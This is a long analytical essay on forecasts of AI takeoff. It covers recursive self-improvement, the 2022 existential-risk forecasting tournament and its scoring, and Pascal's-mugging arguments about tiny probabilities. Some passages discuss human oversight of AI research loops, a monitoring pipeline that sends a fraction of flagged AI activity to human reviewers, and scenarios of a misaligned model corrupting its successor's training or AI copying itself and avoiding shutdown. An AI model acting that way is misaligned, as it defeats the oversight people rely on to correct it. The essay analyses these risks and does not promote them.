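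AI did much better in an experiment at Anthropic. In April 2026 the company gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

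These results are compatible, because the agents excelled when people had defined success as a number and struggled when they had to decide what a good answer would look like. Better agents may narrow the difference. Anthropic also collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, then asked its models what they would have done next. A Claude judge that could see how each session ended preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Since Anthropic chose moments when the human had erred, the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers, and the rise is more informative.

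Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such progress does not shrink the human part of the work. Once companies can delegate a decision to AI, it no longer gives any of them an advantage, so people move on to harder decisions. This has happened often in the history of software. But the argument is hard to refute if every decision AI masters is no longer counted as human work. A fairer test would track whether people spend fewer hours on decisions for each model they develop.

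### Fast adoption inside a laboratory

The most damaging objection to this forecast is that AI companies can adopt AI quickly even if the wider economy changes slowly. A company that uses its own models for research doesn't have to persuade customers, wait for a regulator or retrain an industry, because the engineers who build the tool are also its first users. AI took over most of Anthropic's coding within about 15 months, and the share of research it led rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. If that share follows the S-shaped curve typical of adoption, the February and August figures imply that it will pass 90% by about February 2027. Two data points are a poor basis for a forecast, but the rise between them was much faster than the spread of electricity, which took decades.

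*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argued in 2026 that automation would expand each leading laboratory's effective workforce from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. If so, AI could become much more capable while hospitals and law firms were still learning to use the previous year's models. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* is sceptical, but it also distinguishes AI progress from economic change. It expects models to improve faster but doubts that the wider economy will take off this decade, because machines still have to deal with power grids, courts and physical construction.

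Slow adoption gives workers and governments time to adjust to economic change, but it does much less to prevent a danger that begins inside an AI lab, such as a misaligned model corrupting the training of its successor.

Within the laboratory, the dispute is about the work AI can't yet do. Anthropic replies to sceptics that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that brilliant new ideas are years apart. Even if Claude never acquires good research judgement, each person could direct far more work than before. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from the same division of labour that the need for human direction will limit the pace. If directing always takes 5% of the original working time, the work could still go up to 20 times as fast, though research compute might run short sooner. A human bottleneck of that size would prevent an endless explosion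 but not a very rapid transition. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion would hold only if the time people spend on direction grew as AI did more.

### Borrowing from past technologies

Narayanan and Kapoor criticise forecasts of sudden change, but they also extrapolate. They do so from the experience of electricity, computers and the internet, where METR's followers use a line on a graph. A handful of past technologies is a small sample, and the forecast depends heavily on which ones are chosen.

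The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the choice between the two forecasts depends only on whether AI will eventually be able to do everything a person can. Electricity couldn't redesign the factories that used it, but AI might help with its own adoption by rewriting old software, training staff or managing other AI systems. The blogger also suggests that companies could teach AI the remaining skills by paying people to record themselves at work and training models on the recordings. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, in Import AI (2026), similarly argues that AI can't be treated as a normal technology if it advances as much as he expects.

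This is a difference from earlier inventions, but it doesn't remove every delay. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of Indian drug companies in the 1990s, which invented cheaper alternatives to Western firms' slow and costly methods but still needed years of trials and negotiations with regulators. AI that found a way around an obstacle might face a similar wait. Some delays also exist because people want them. For example, a hospital can require a doctor's signature however good the software becomes.

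AI's results in mathematics more directly challenge the idea that human experts are already close to the limit. Understanding AI reported that in November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The proof contradicts the assumption that AI would level off near the ability of a good professional, at least where a computer can check the answer. The results have less bearing on Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about elections and persuasion, where chance and other people's choices may limit any forecaster or speaker, however intelligent.

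Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that readers who warmed to their thesis after the disappointing launch of GPT-5 may have misunderstood it. Their forecast is about adoption, so the strength or weakness of a new model is little evidence for or against it. The forecast would be in doubt if strong models began to change hospitals, courts and factories within a few years.

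### The exception for a closed loop

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay rejected fast takeoff outright. In a July 2026 talk, Narayanan defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He said he took that possibility seriously but was not very worried about it. This condition makes the forecast more defensible but less of a rival, because takeoff forecasters predict exactly such a discontinuity. By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had founded a research organisation whose subjects include the prospects for recursive self-improvement (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than model abilities do, and they want resilience to become central to managing the risks.

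Narayanan doesn't think closed-loop self-improvement would necessarily produce superintelligence, since he sees the main bottlenecks as external to AI. But he accepts that it could break the balance that keeps people in control. He sees the human bottleneck as a safety feature. People needn't check every task, as long as they intervene at enough points and companies invest in helping them understand what AI is doing. He therefore calls closed-loop self-improvement a more important and tractable target for regulation than computing power, superintelligence or particular harms. Checking whether people approve the steps of a training run is easier than deciding whether a model is superintelligent.

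Some of the companies that take fast progress most seriously agree on this target. Narayanan quotes OpenAI's position that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

It is hard to decide how much oversight keeps a loop open. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on norms, law and liability to keep people accountable, but liability mostly applies to products that reach customers rather than to a laboratory's internal research. Competition also gives each company a reason to remove slow human checks. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 records of AI activity each week, and that about 50 of the most urgent, or one in 2,000, go to human reviewers. That may be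 enough if the automatic ranking reliably puts the dangerous records at the top. A law that only required human involvement somewhere in the process would permit this arrangement, so an effective law would have to specify which decisions people must make and what they must understand before making them.

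## The 2022 forecasting tournament and the record of both sides

The takeoff forecasts and the slower rival forecast both depend on judgements that current data can't settle, so people often look at the forecasters' past records instead. Critics point to decades of failed predictions about thinking machines, and enthusiasts point to recent results that came years earlier than most people expected. Neither list is a fair sample, because people mostly remember predictions that were spectacularly right or wrong. Collecting forecasts from both sides before anyone knows the answers is more informative, and the organisers of a large tournament did this in 2022.

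### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about politics and economics over a year or two. The others were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or climate change. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

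In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director described the method. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams of people like themselves, then moved into mixed teams, and finally read what other teams had written. They revised their forecasts as they went. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

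For questions with answers by 2024 or 2030, the organisers set money aside and used a proper scoring rule, under which people do best on average by reporting what they believe. A common rule penalises forecasters by the square of their error. Someone who thinks an event has a 10% chance can expect a penalty of 0.09 for saying 10%, 0.10 for saying zero and 0.13 for saying 30%.

Forecasters can't usefully be paid for accuracy on human extinction by 2100, because the payment would come too late to matter or nobody would be left to collect it. The organisers instead rewarded participants for predicting what superforecasters and other experts would say. In a separate experiment with 1,500 members of the public, this worked about as well as rewarding accuracy, but the experiment covered only questions that were soon resolved. The published extinction figures are mostly the participants' own beliefs,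 which were not rewarded for accuracy.

The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. "Extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained, and "catastrophe" meant that at least 10% of humanity died within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2% |
| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.5% | 0.07% |
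| Natural events such as asteroid impacts cause extinction | 0.004% | almost the same |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The AI experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The two groups agreed about asteroids, which suggests that the experts weren't simply bad at handling small probabilities. Both groups could estimate natural risks from the historical record, but there is no such record for AI.

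Over months of argument, the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. Some of the change may be due to dropouts, which a commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* puts at 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side changed the other's views much. They suspect that participants looked for evidence confirming their views when no result would soon prove them wrong. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

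### How far to trust the two medians

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement has long treated AI catastrophe as a priority, so including so many attendees probably raised the experts' estimates. But Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy to take part, which would have lowered the experts' median. Three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks weren't real, which would have raised the superforecasters' median.

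In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander quotes the superforecaster Peter McCluskey, who did not notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he dealt with. Many superforecasters told McCluskey that recent AI progress was hype. After studying the tournament, Alexander lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI only from 33% to 20–25%, partly because McCluskey's account made the sceptics' arguments sound weak.

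The format of the question may matter even more than the choice of participants. When the institute asked several hundred members of the public for the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, their median was 2%. It then showed the same people the odds of some known rare events and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. In a follow-up, some people chose the lowest odds on the list, even after the researchers had removed the smallest examples. They may have wanted to say "very unlikely" without having a number in mind. Karger said in 2024 that the institute hadn't yet repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters, so nobody knew how much the format had affected the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

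### Answers to the short-range questions

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, shows the probability each group had given to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
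| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI systems reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. Together, the four results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but they all depended on the same progress in language models. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by less than 4 to 1.

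The experts' advantage on AI didn't extend to other technologies. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change in both fields, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on carbon capture. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

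Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. This somewhat supports people who extrapolate METR's graph a year or two ahead. It doesn't help much with forecasting a takeoff, because a trend line can't show when the trend will change.

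### Why good forecasts of AI say little about extinction

Someone can badly underestimate AI's capabilities and still be right that it won't kill everyone. Extinction also requires that AI systems acquire dangerous aims or that people misuse them, that society fails to stop them, and that the damage reaches even remote populations. An AI system's score on a mathematics test has little bearing on these other conditions.

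After the tournament, the organisers asked the superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that could replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Astral Codex Ten reports that their median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%. Even assuming such AI would arrive, then, their estimate was well below the experts' 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and how worried they were.

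In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together a smaller group to try to find the source of the disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls between 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. Staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and other effective altruists had recommended the experts, so they were not a neutral sample. The experts' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

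Participants also looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance, so the answer would on average close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

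Both groups saw about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically important kinds of thinking by 2100. They disagreed far more about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. But over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance to a group of very bad outcomes from AI, close to the concerned group's 40%. Much of the dispute about extinction this century is therefore about speed, which is also the subject of takeoff forecasts. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived.

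### The enthusiasts' record

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. Good's guess that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before 2000 was also wrong. These errors justify some distrust of confident dates, but they came from people who had seen only the first simple programs. They don't show that forecasts based on today's AI systems must also be too early.

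Kurzweil made enough predictions for others to score his accuracy. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009 and 2019 in detail. Kurzweil himself graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 86% as entirely or essentially correct. But volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong rated fewer than half of the 2009 predictions as true or mostly true, and more than half of those for 2019 as outright false.

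The two grades differ so much partly because many of the predictions were vague. If a prediction says only that a technology will be "common", the grader has to decide how common. Clearer predictions could fail even when the technology existed. Kurzweil expected people in 2009 to dictate most text. Dictation software was on sale by then, but people kept typing. Such failures support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slower than invention. They are weaker evidence about Kurzweil's best-known forecast, also from 1999, that AI would reach human level by 2029. Many experts once considered that date absurdly early, but it no longer looks extreme.

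Kokotajlo's reputation rests largely on *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It went year by year and anticipated popular chatbots, models that reason in written steps, and American restrictions on chip exports. It was too cautious about the negotiation game Diplomacy, which Kokotajlo expected AI to play as well as human experts in 2025. Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate ideological territories, which hasn't happened on the scale he described.

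This is an impressive record for such a detailed story, and the later grading of *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo's team adds to it. But the 2021 essay gave few probabilities, so nobody can say how surprised he should have been by its errors. It also stopped before the takeoff, so its successes show that he understood where language models were heading but don't test his view of what happens once AI automates research.

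People remember Kokotajlo's essay because so much of it came true. If 200 people each publish a bold forecast with a 5% chance of success, about ten will be right by luck, and readers will later hear mostly about those ten. Critics who quote Simon and Minsky select failed forecasts instead, since hardly anyone quotes the researchers of the 1960s who expected slow progress. Sceptics have also been famously embarrassed, as when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus derided computer chess in 1965 and lost to a chess program two years later.

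A fairer comparison uses forecasts that both sides made about the same event. In late 2021 Yudkowsky put the chance of AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 16% or more, and Christiano, who expected smoother progress, put it at about 8%. Yudkowsky's figure was seven times the superforecasters' 2.3%, but even he thought AI would probably fail, so on this question the people accused of exaggerating had underestimated AI.

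### What AI researchers expect

In autumn 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those they contacted. Slightly more than half gave about even or better odds that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. Many researchers therefore took the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously, but they hadn't reached a consensus on it.

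Wording greatly affected their answers. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every occupation, they gave a 50% chance only by 2116, although an occupation is just a collection of tasks. Their median probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5%. Among other respondents, whose question named human inability to control AI as the cause, the median was 10%. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, but naming a cause seems to have raised the estimates, as it did in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment.

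The survey is also three years old, and expectations can shift quickly. Its 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the date in a similar survey the year before. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If the chance were the same every year, that would imply about 6% for the first year. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came a year later. Even so, most of the panel's forecasts were far below those of AI company leaders, and one early success can't show that the leaders are right about superintelligence.

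Interviews give a better idea of why researchers disagree. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, including concerns about limits on computing power and data.

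These proportions don't represent AI researchers as a whole, because Field and colleagues found some of the 182 people they invited by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and recruited ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The contrast between company and academic researchers is more useful. Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that raising the subject could make a person look like a crackpot. Company researchers see newer models, but their employers attract believers and profit from optimism, so neither group's view is a neutral check on the other's.

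Some interviewees had named a task horizon of about 40 hours as a milestone on the way to automated research. GPT-6 Astra reached roughly that level by November 2026, which weakens the doubts about long tasks. Fifteen interviewees thought, in some form, that choosing a good research idea is harder than carrying it out, and the longer task horizon doesn't address that doubt.

### What better records could settle

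Forecasting records are best at settling disputes about capabilities and dates, but a single result can count for much more in one direction than in the other. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1. A sceptic can therefore be right for years and gain little credibility, but lose much of it after one wrong forecast.

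If AI hasn't caused human extinction by 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' forecast of 0.38% over the experts' 3% by only 1.03 to 1. Extinction would favour the experts' forecast more strongly, but nobody would be left to compare the two.

Smaller harms could provide better evidence because they show whether greater capability leads to damage. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about AI incidents well short of a global catastrophe and about losses from cybercrime in a 2026 round, described in its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. If forecasters who expect serious harm keep doing better on such questions, their estimates of larger disasters will deserve more weight. But the inference will remain uncertain, since how well a society copes with fraud may not show whether it can prevent an AI takeover.

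The two sides may not need to agree on the probability before they act. Several sceptics in the 2023 collaboration considered even a 1% risk high. When the tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential disasters, both the experts and the superforecasters gave the largest share to AI.

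## Pascal's mugging and the case for preparing for unlikely disasters

When critics call takeoff forecasts exaggerated, defenders often reply that a small chance of an enormous disaster still deserves attention. If even sceptics would spend money on the risk from AI, its exact probability may matter less than the dispute suggests. But this argument works well for some probabilities and leads to absurd conclusions for others, so it has to be checked with numbers.

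### What a billion dollars would buy

The reply uses expected value. The guide *Tiny probabilities of great value* explains that, by this standard, a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people is better than saving one person for certain, even though the gamble will probably save nobody.

In a paper on the far future, the philosopher Petra Kosonen assumes that a $1 billion programme would reduce the risk of human extinction from AI by one hundredth. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* describes the resulting estimate as conservative. A risk of 1% would fall to 0.99%. With 8 billion lives at stake, the programme would save 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. If the initial risk were one in a million, the programme would save only 80 lives in expectation, at $12.5 million each.

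For comparison, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that malaria nets prevent the death of a young child for about $3,710 (cited in Wilkinson 2020, *In Defense of Fanaticism*). The table shows the cost per expected life saved by the AI programme, first counting only people alive today and then counting 10¹⁶ future people. That is how many would live if Earth supported a billion people at a time for a billion years and each lived for a century.

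| Risk of extinction from AI | Cost per life, people alive today | Cost per life, 10¹⁶ future people |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (tournament experts) | $420 | 0.03 cents |
| 1% | $1,250 | 0.1 cents |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | $3,300 | 0.3 cents |
| One in a million | $12.5 million | $10 |

If we count only people alive today, the programme is as cost-effective as malaria nets when the risk is about one in 300. The superforecasters' median estimate in the 2022 tournament was slightly higher than that. Someone who shares their doubts about AI catastrophe could therefore support the programme for the same reason they would support a malaria charity, without considering the far future. But the result depends heavily on how well the programme works. If it removed only a thousandth of the risk, even the experts' 3% estimate would be slightly too low for the programme to match malaria nets.

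Counting future people reverses the answer for the smallest risk. At one in a million, the programme goes from 3,400 times as expensive as malaria nets to 370 times cheaper, and it would remain the better choice until the risk fell below one in 370 million. This assumes that people who may never exist count as much as people who already do, which many readers will reject. If the risk is moderate, a future shorter than a billion years is enough. Kosonen assumes a 0.1% risk from AI and calculates that humanity would have to last only another 265 years for work on AI safety to save more lives per dollar than malaria nets.

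### The mugger's offer

A calculation that makes a one-in-a-million risk worth $1 billion can also make far smaller chances outweigh everything else. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. The number 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion threes. The stranger's number has one more arrow and is incomparably larger. A sensible person gives the threat a tiny probability, but adding an arrow increases the number of victims much faster than it makes the story less believable. The expected number of deaths is still enormous, so it seems the person should pay.

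The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because heaven would be infinitely good. One standard answer is that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists, and their infinite rewards cancel out. Yudkowsky thought that finite threats would be unlikely to cancel exactly. An AI that multiplied probabilities by outcomes would then base everything it did on tiny differences between absurd possibilities. He said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay the mugger, and asked philosophers for a solution.

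In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal refuses, because the more money the mugger promises, the less likely he is to have it. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks how likely he is to keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The money in his wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal hands over the wallet because he would lose one happy day and gain an expected 100.

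Pascal's error may be giving the same probability to promises of every size. If a promise ten times as large were always at least ten times less likely to be kept, a bigger offer would never have a higher expected value. Pascal reasons this way about money but stops when the mugger mentions magic. Yudkowsky considered a similar rule, that explanations are less likely the more computation they require. He called it a hack because it would also favour the theory that distant galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop.

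### Every way out has a cost

Philosophers call the principle that leads Pascal to pay "fanaticism". It says that however good a guaranteed outcome is, a tiny chance of a sufficiently better one is worth more. Expected value theory implies this if there is no upper limit to how good an outcome can be.

A common defence of maximising expected value is that results average out over many gambles. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) shows why this doesn't help Pascal. In Kosonen's example, Satan offers humanity a coin toss every fifty years, with a vast paradise for heads and fifty years of agony for tails. The coin is so biased that heads will almost certainly not come up in 20 million tosses. Accepting all of those tosses maximises expected value but almost guarantees a billion years of agony.

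The philosopher Bradley Monton proposed in 2019 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero before they calculate, which explains why it seems sane to walk away from the mugger. The idea goes back to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1714. The naturalist Buffon later suggested ignoring anything less likely than one in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day. Condorcet, another eighteenth-century mathematician, suggested one in 144,768. Monton considers the threshold "subjective within reason".

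But whether a probability is small depends on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. The chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity on 4 January 2055 is below any threshold, while the chance of extinction from some cause this century is not. In a lottery with a million tickets, each result has a one-in-a-million chance, yet one of them must happen. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any method for deciding which small probabilities to ignore leads either back to fanaticism or to circular preferences.

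A more careful version ignores only the best and worst outcomes, up to a small total probability at each end. According to Kosonen, this version would still count extinction, because there is a meaningful chance of even worse futures, and these would use up the probability ignored at the bad end.

Wilkinson thinks people should accept fanaticism. He asks readers to choose between spending $2,000 to save one person from malaria and spending it on research with a minute chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. His own intuition favours the malaria charity, but he doesn't trust it, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, many wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. These findings are good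 reasons to distrust people who dismiss a 1% risk from AI. They offer less support for betting on odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰, because no experiment can show what the right answer is.

Wilkinson's main argument is that rejecting fanaticism has strange consequences. One way to reject it is to put an upper limit on the total value of all lives. The more good lives there have already been, the closer the total is to the limit and the less another one adds. Whether to save lives today could then depend on how well people's lives went in ancient Egypt. *Tiny probabilities of great value* points out a weakness in such arguments. When the principle that distant, unaffected events shouldn't matter is extended to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, it contradicts another plausible principle. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson maintains that his argument survives the objections.

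Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every position on such gambles has uncomfortable consequences. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 99.9% chance of working. He then keeps offering ten times as many years for another 0.1% reduction in the probability. After ten trades, the ticket has a 99% chance of giving ten billion years. After 50,000 trades, it would give 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

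Each trade looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Anyone who evaluates such choices has to accept one of three things:

- Someone "reckless" will give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough gain.
- Someone "timid" will sometimes refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- Anyone who avoids both must deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

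Recklessness also has the problem that any chance of an infinite reward outweighs every finite one. Timidity makes choices depend on what happens in remote galaxies as well as what happened in ancient Egypt. Being unsure which theory is right may not help either. Beckstead and Thomas argue that someone who handles that uncertainty by maximising expected value must act recklessly if they give recklessness any credence.

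The proof applies to every theory of this kind, so a critic can't defeat the case for AI safety merely by showing that expected value has absurd implications at the extremes. The alternatives have absurd implications too. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* compares these theories to classical mechanics, which works well for everyday objects but fails at extreme speeds and for extremely small masses. The practical question is therefore whether AI risk is one of the extreme cases.

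### Why a risk of 1% is not a mugging

*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) criticises the common habit of using "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes. A 1% risk is 100 trillion times as likely as the mugger's promise. Monton's proposal gives no reason to ignore a 1% risk or the superforecasters' 0.38%, because they are 100 times and 38 times Buffon's threshold.

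A 1% risk can also matter without an astronomical number of victims, since the programme costs $1,250 per life even if we count only people alive today. The averaging defence works better here too, because a civilisation that faced a hundred independent 1% risks would have a 63% chance of suffering at least one disaster. Evidence can raise or lower an estimate of AI risk, whereas Pascal has only the mugger's word.

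The probability of preventing the disaster is much smaller than the probability of the disaster itself. The $1 billion programme lowers a 1% risk by one in 10,000, which is Buffon's threshold. On the same assumptions, a private donation of $10,000 lowers it by one in a billion. A donor who ignores tiny probabilities might accept that the danger is real and still see no reason to give.

Kosonen replies that people should consider what they can achieve together. If an asteroid were approaching and each available defence had a tiny chance of stopping it, launching all of them might almost guarantee success, but someone who judged each launch separately would launch none. A commenter on the summary objects that a donor controls only one donation and can't choose what everyone else does. This is less of a problem for governments, which can fund whole programmes. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* uses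 seat belts to suggest a compromise. The risk on any single drive is minute, but the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about one in 100, so a general policy of wearing a belt makes sense. The same reasoning doesn't justify every sacrifice for a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous reward.

Some arguments about AI risk resemble a mugging. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) has a stranger in a pub ask for a pint because everyday actions have some minute chance of affecting humanity's future. The stranger's argument relies on a very large future and realistic odds rather than magic powers. An appeal for $10,000 that succeeds only if the donor counts 10¹⁶ future people has the same structure, unlike the case for a government programme against a 1% risk.

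### When the argument may be wrong

Some sceptics would say that the risk is far below 1%. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a very low estimate can be misleading even if it comes from a good argument. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. The full probability also includes the cases where it is flawed:

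risk = (risk if sound × chance it is sound) + (risk if flawed × chance it is flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the original estimate. Almost all of that risk comes from the chance of a flaw, so the result would be almost the same if the argument had put the risk at zero. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on catastrophic risks. By the same calculation, starting from an estimate that low instead of one in a billion would make no practical difference to the overall risk.

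The chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also cite a finding that about 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Most were minor, such as rounding mistakes, but a forecast about AI also depends on theories that nobody has been able to test.

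The same correction applies to arguments for doom. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument lowers very high estimates of risk as well as raising very low ones. The table uses a 1% risk for cases where the argument is flawed.

| Risk according to the argument | Chance the argument is flawed | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.1% | one in 100,000 |
| One in a billion | 10% | one in 1,000 |
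| 90% | 0.1% | 89.9% |
| 90% | 50% | 45.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 9.9% |

Slight doubt about an argument greatly changes a tiny probability estimate but hardly affects a high one. Lowering an estimate from 90% to 10% takes serious doubt. Such doubt is reasonable for a long argument that depends on automated research, continued acceleration and misaligned AI systems, but a 10% risk is still too high to ignore.

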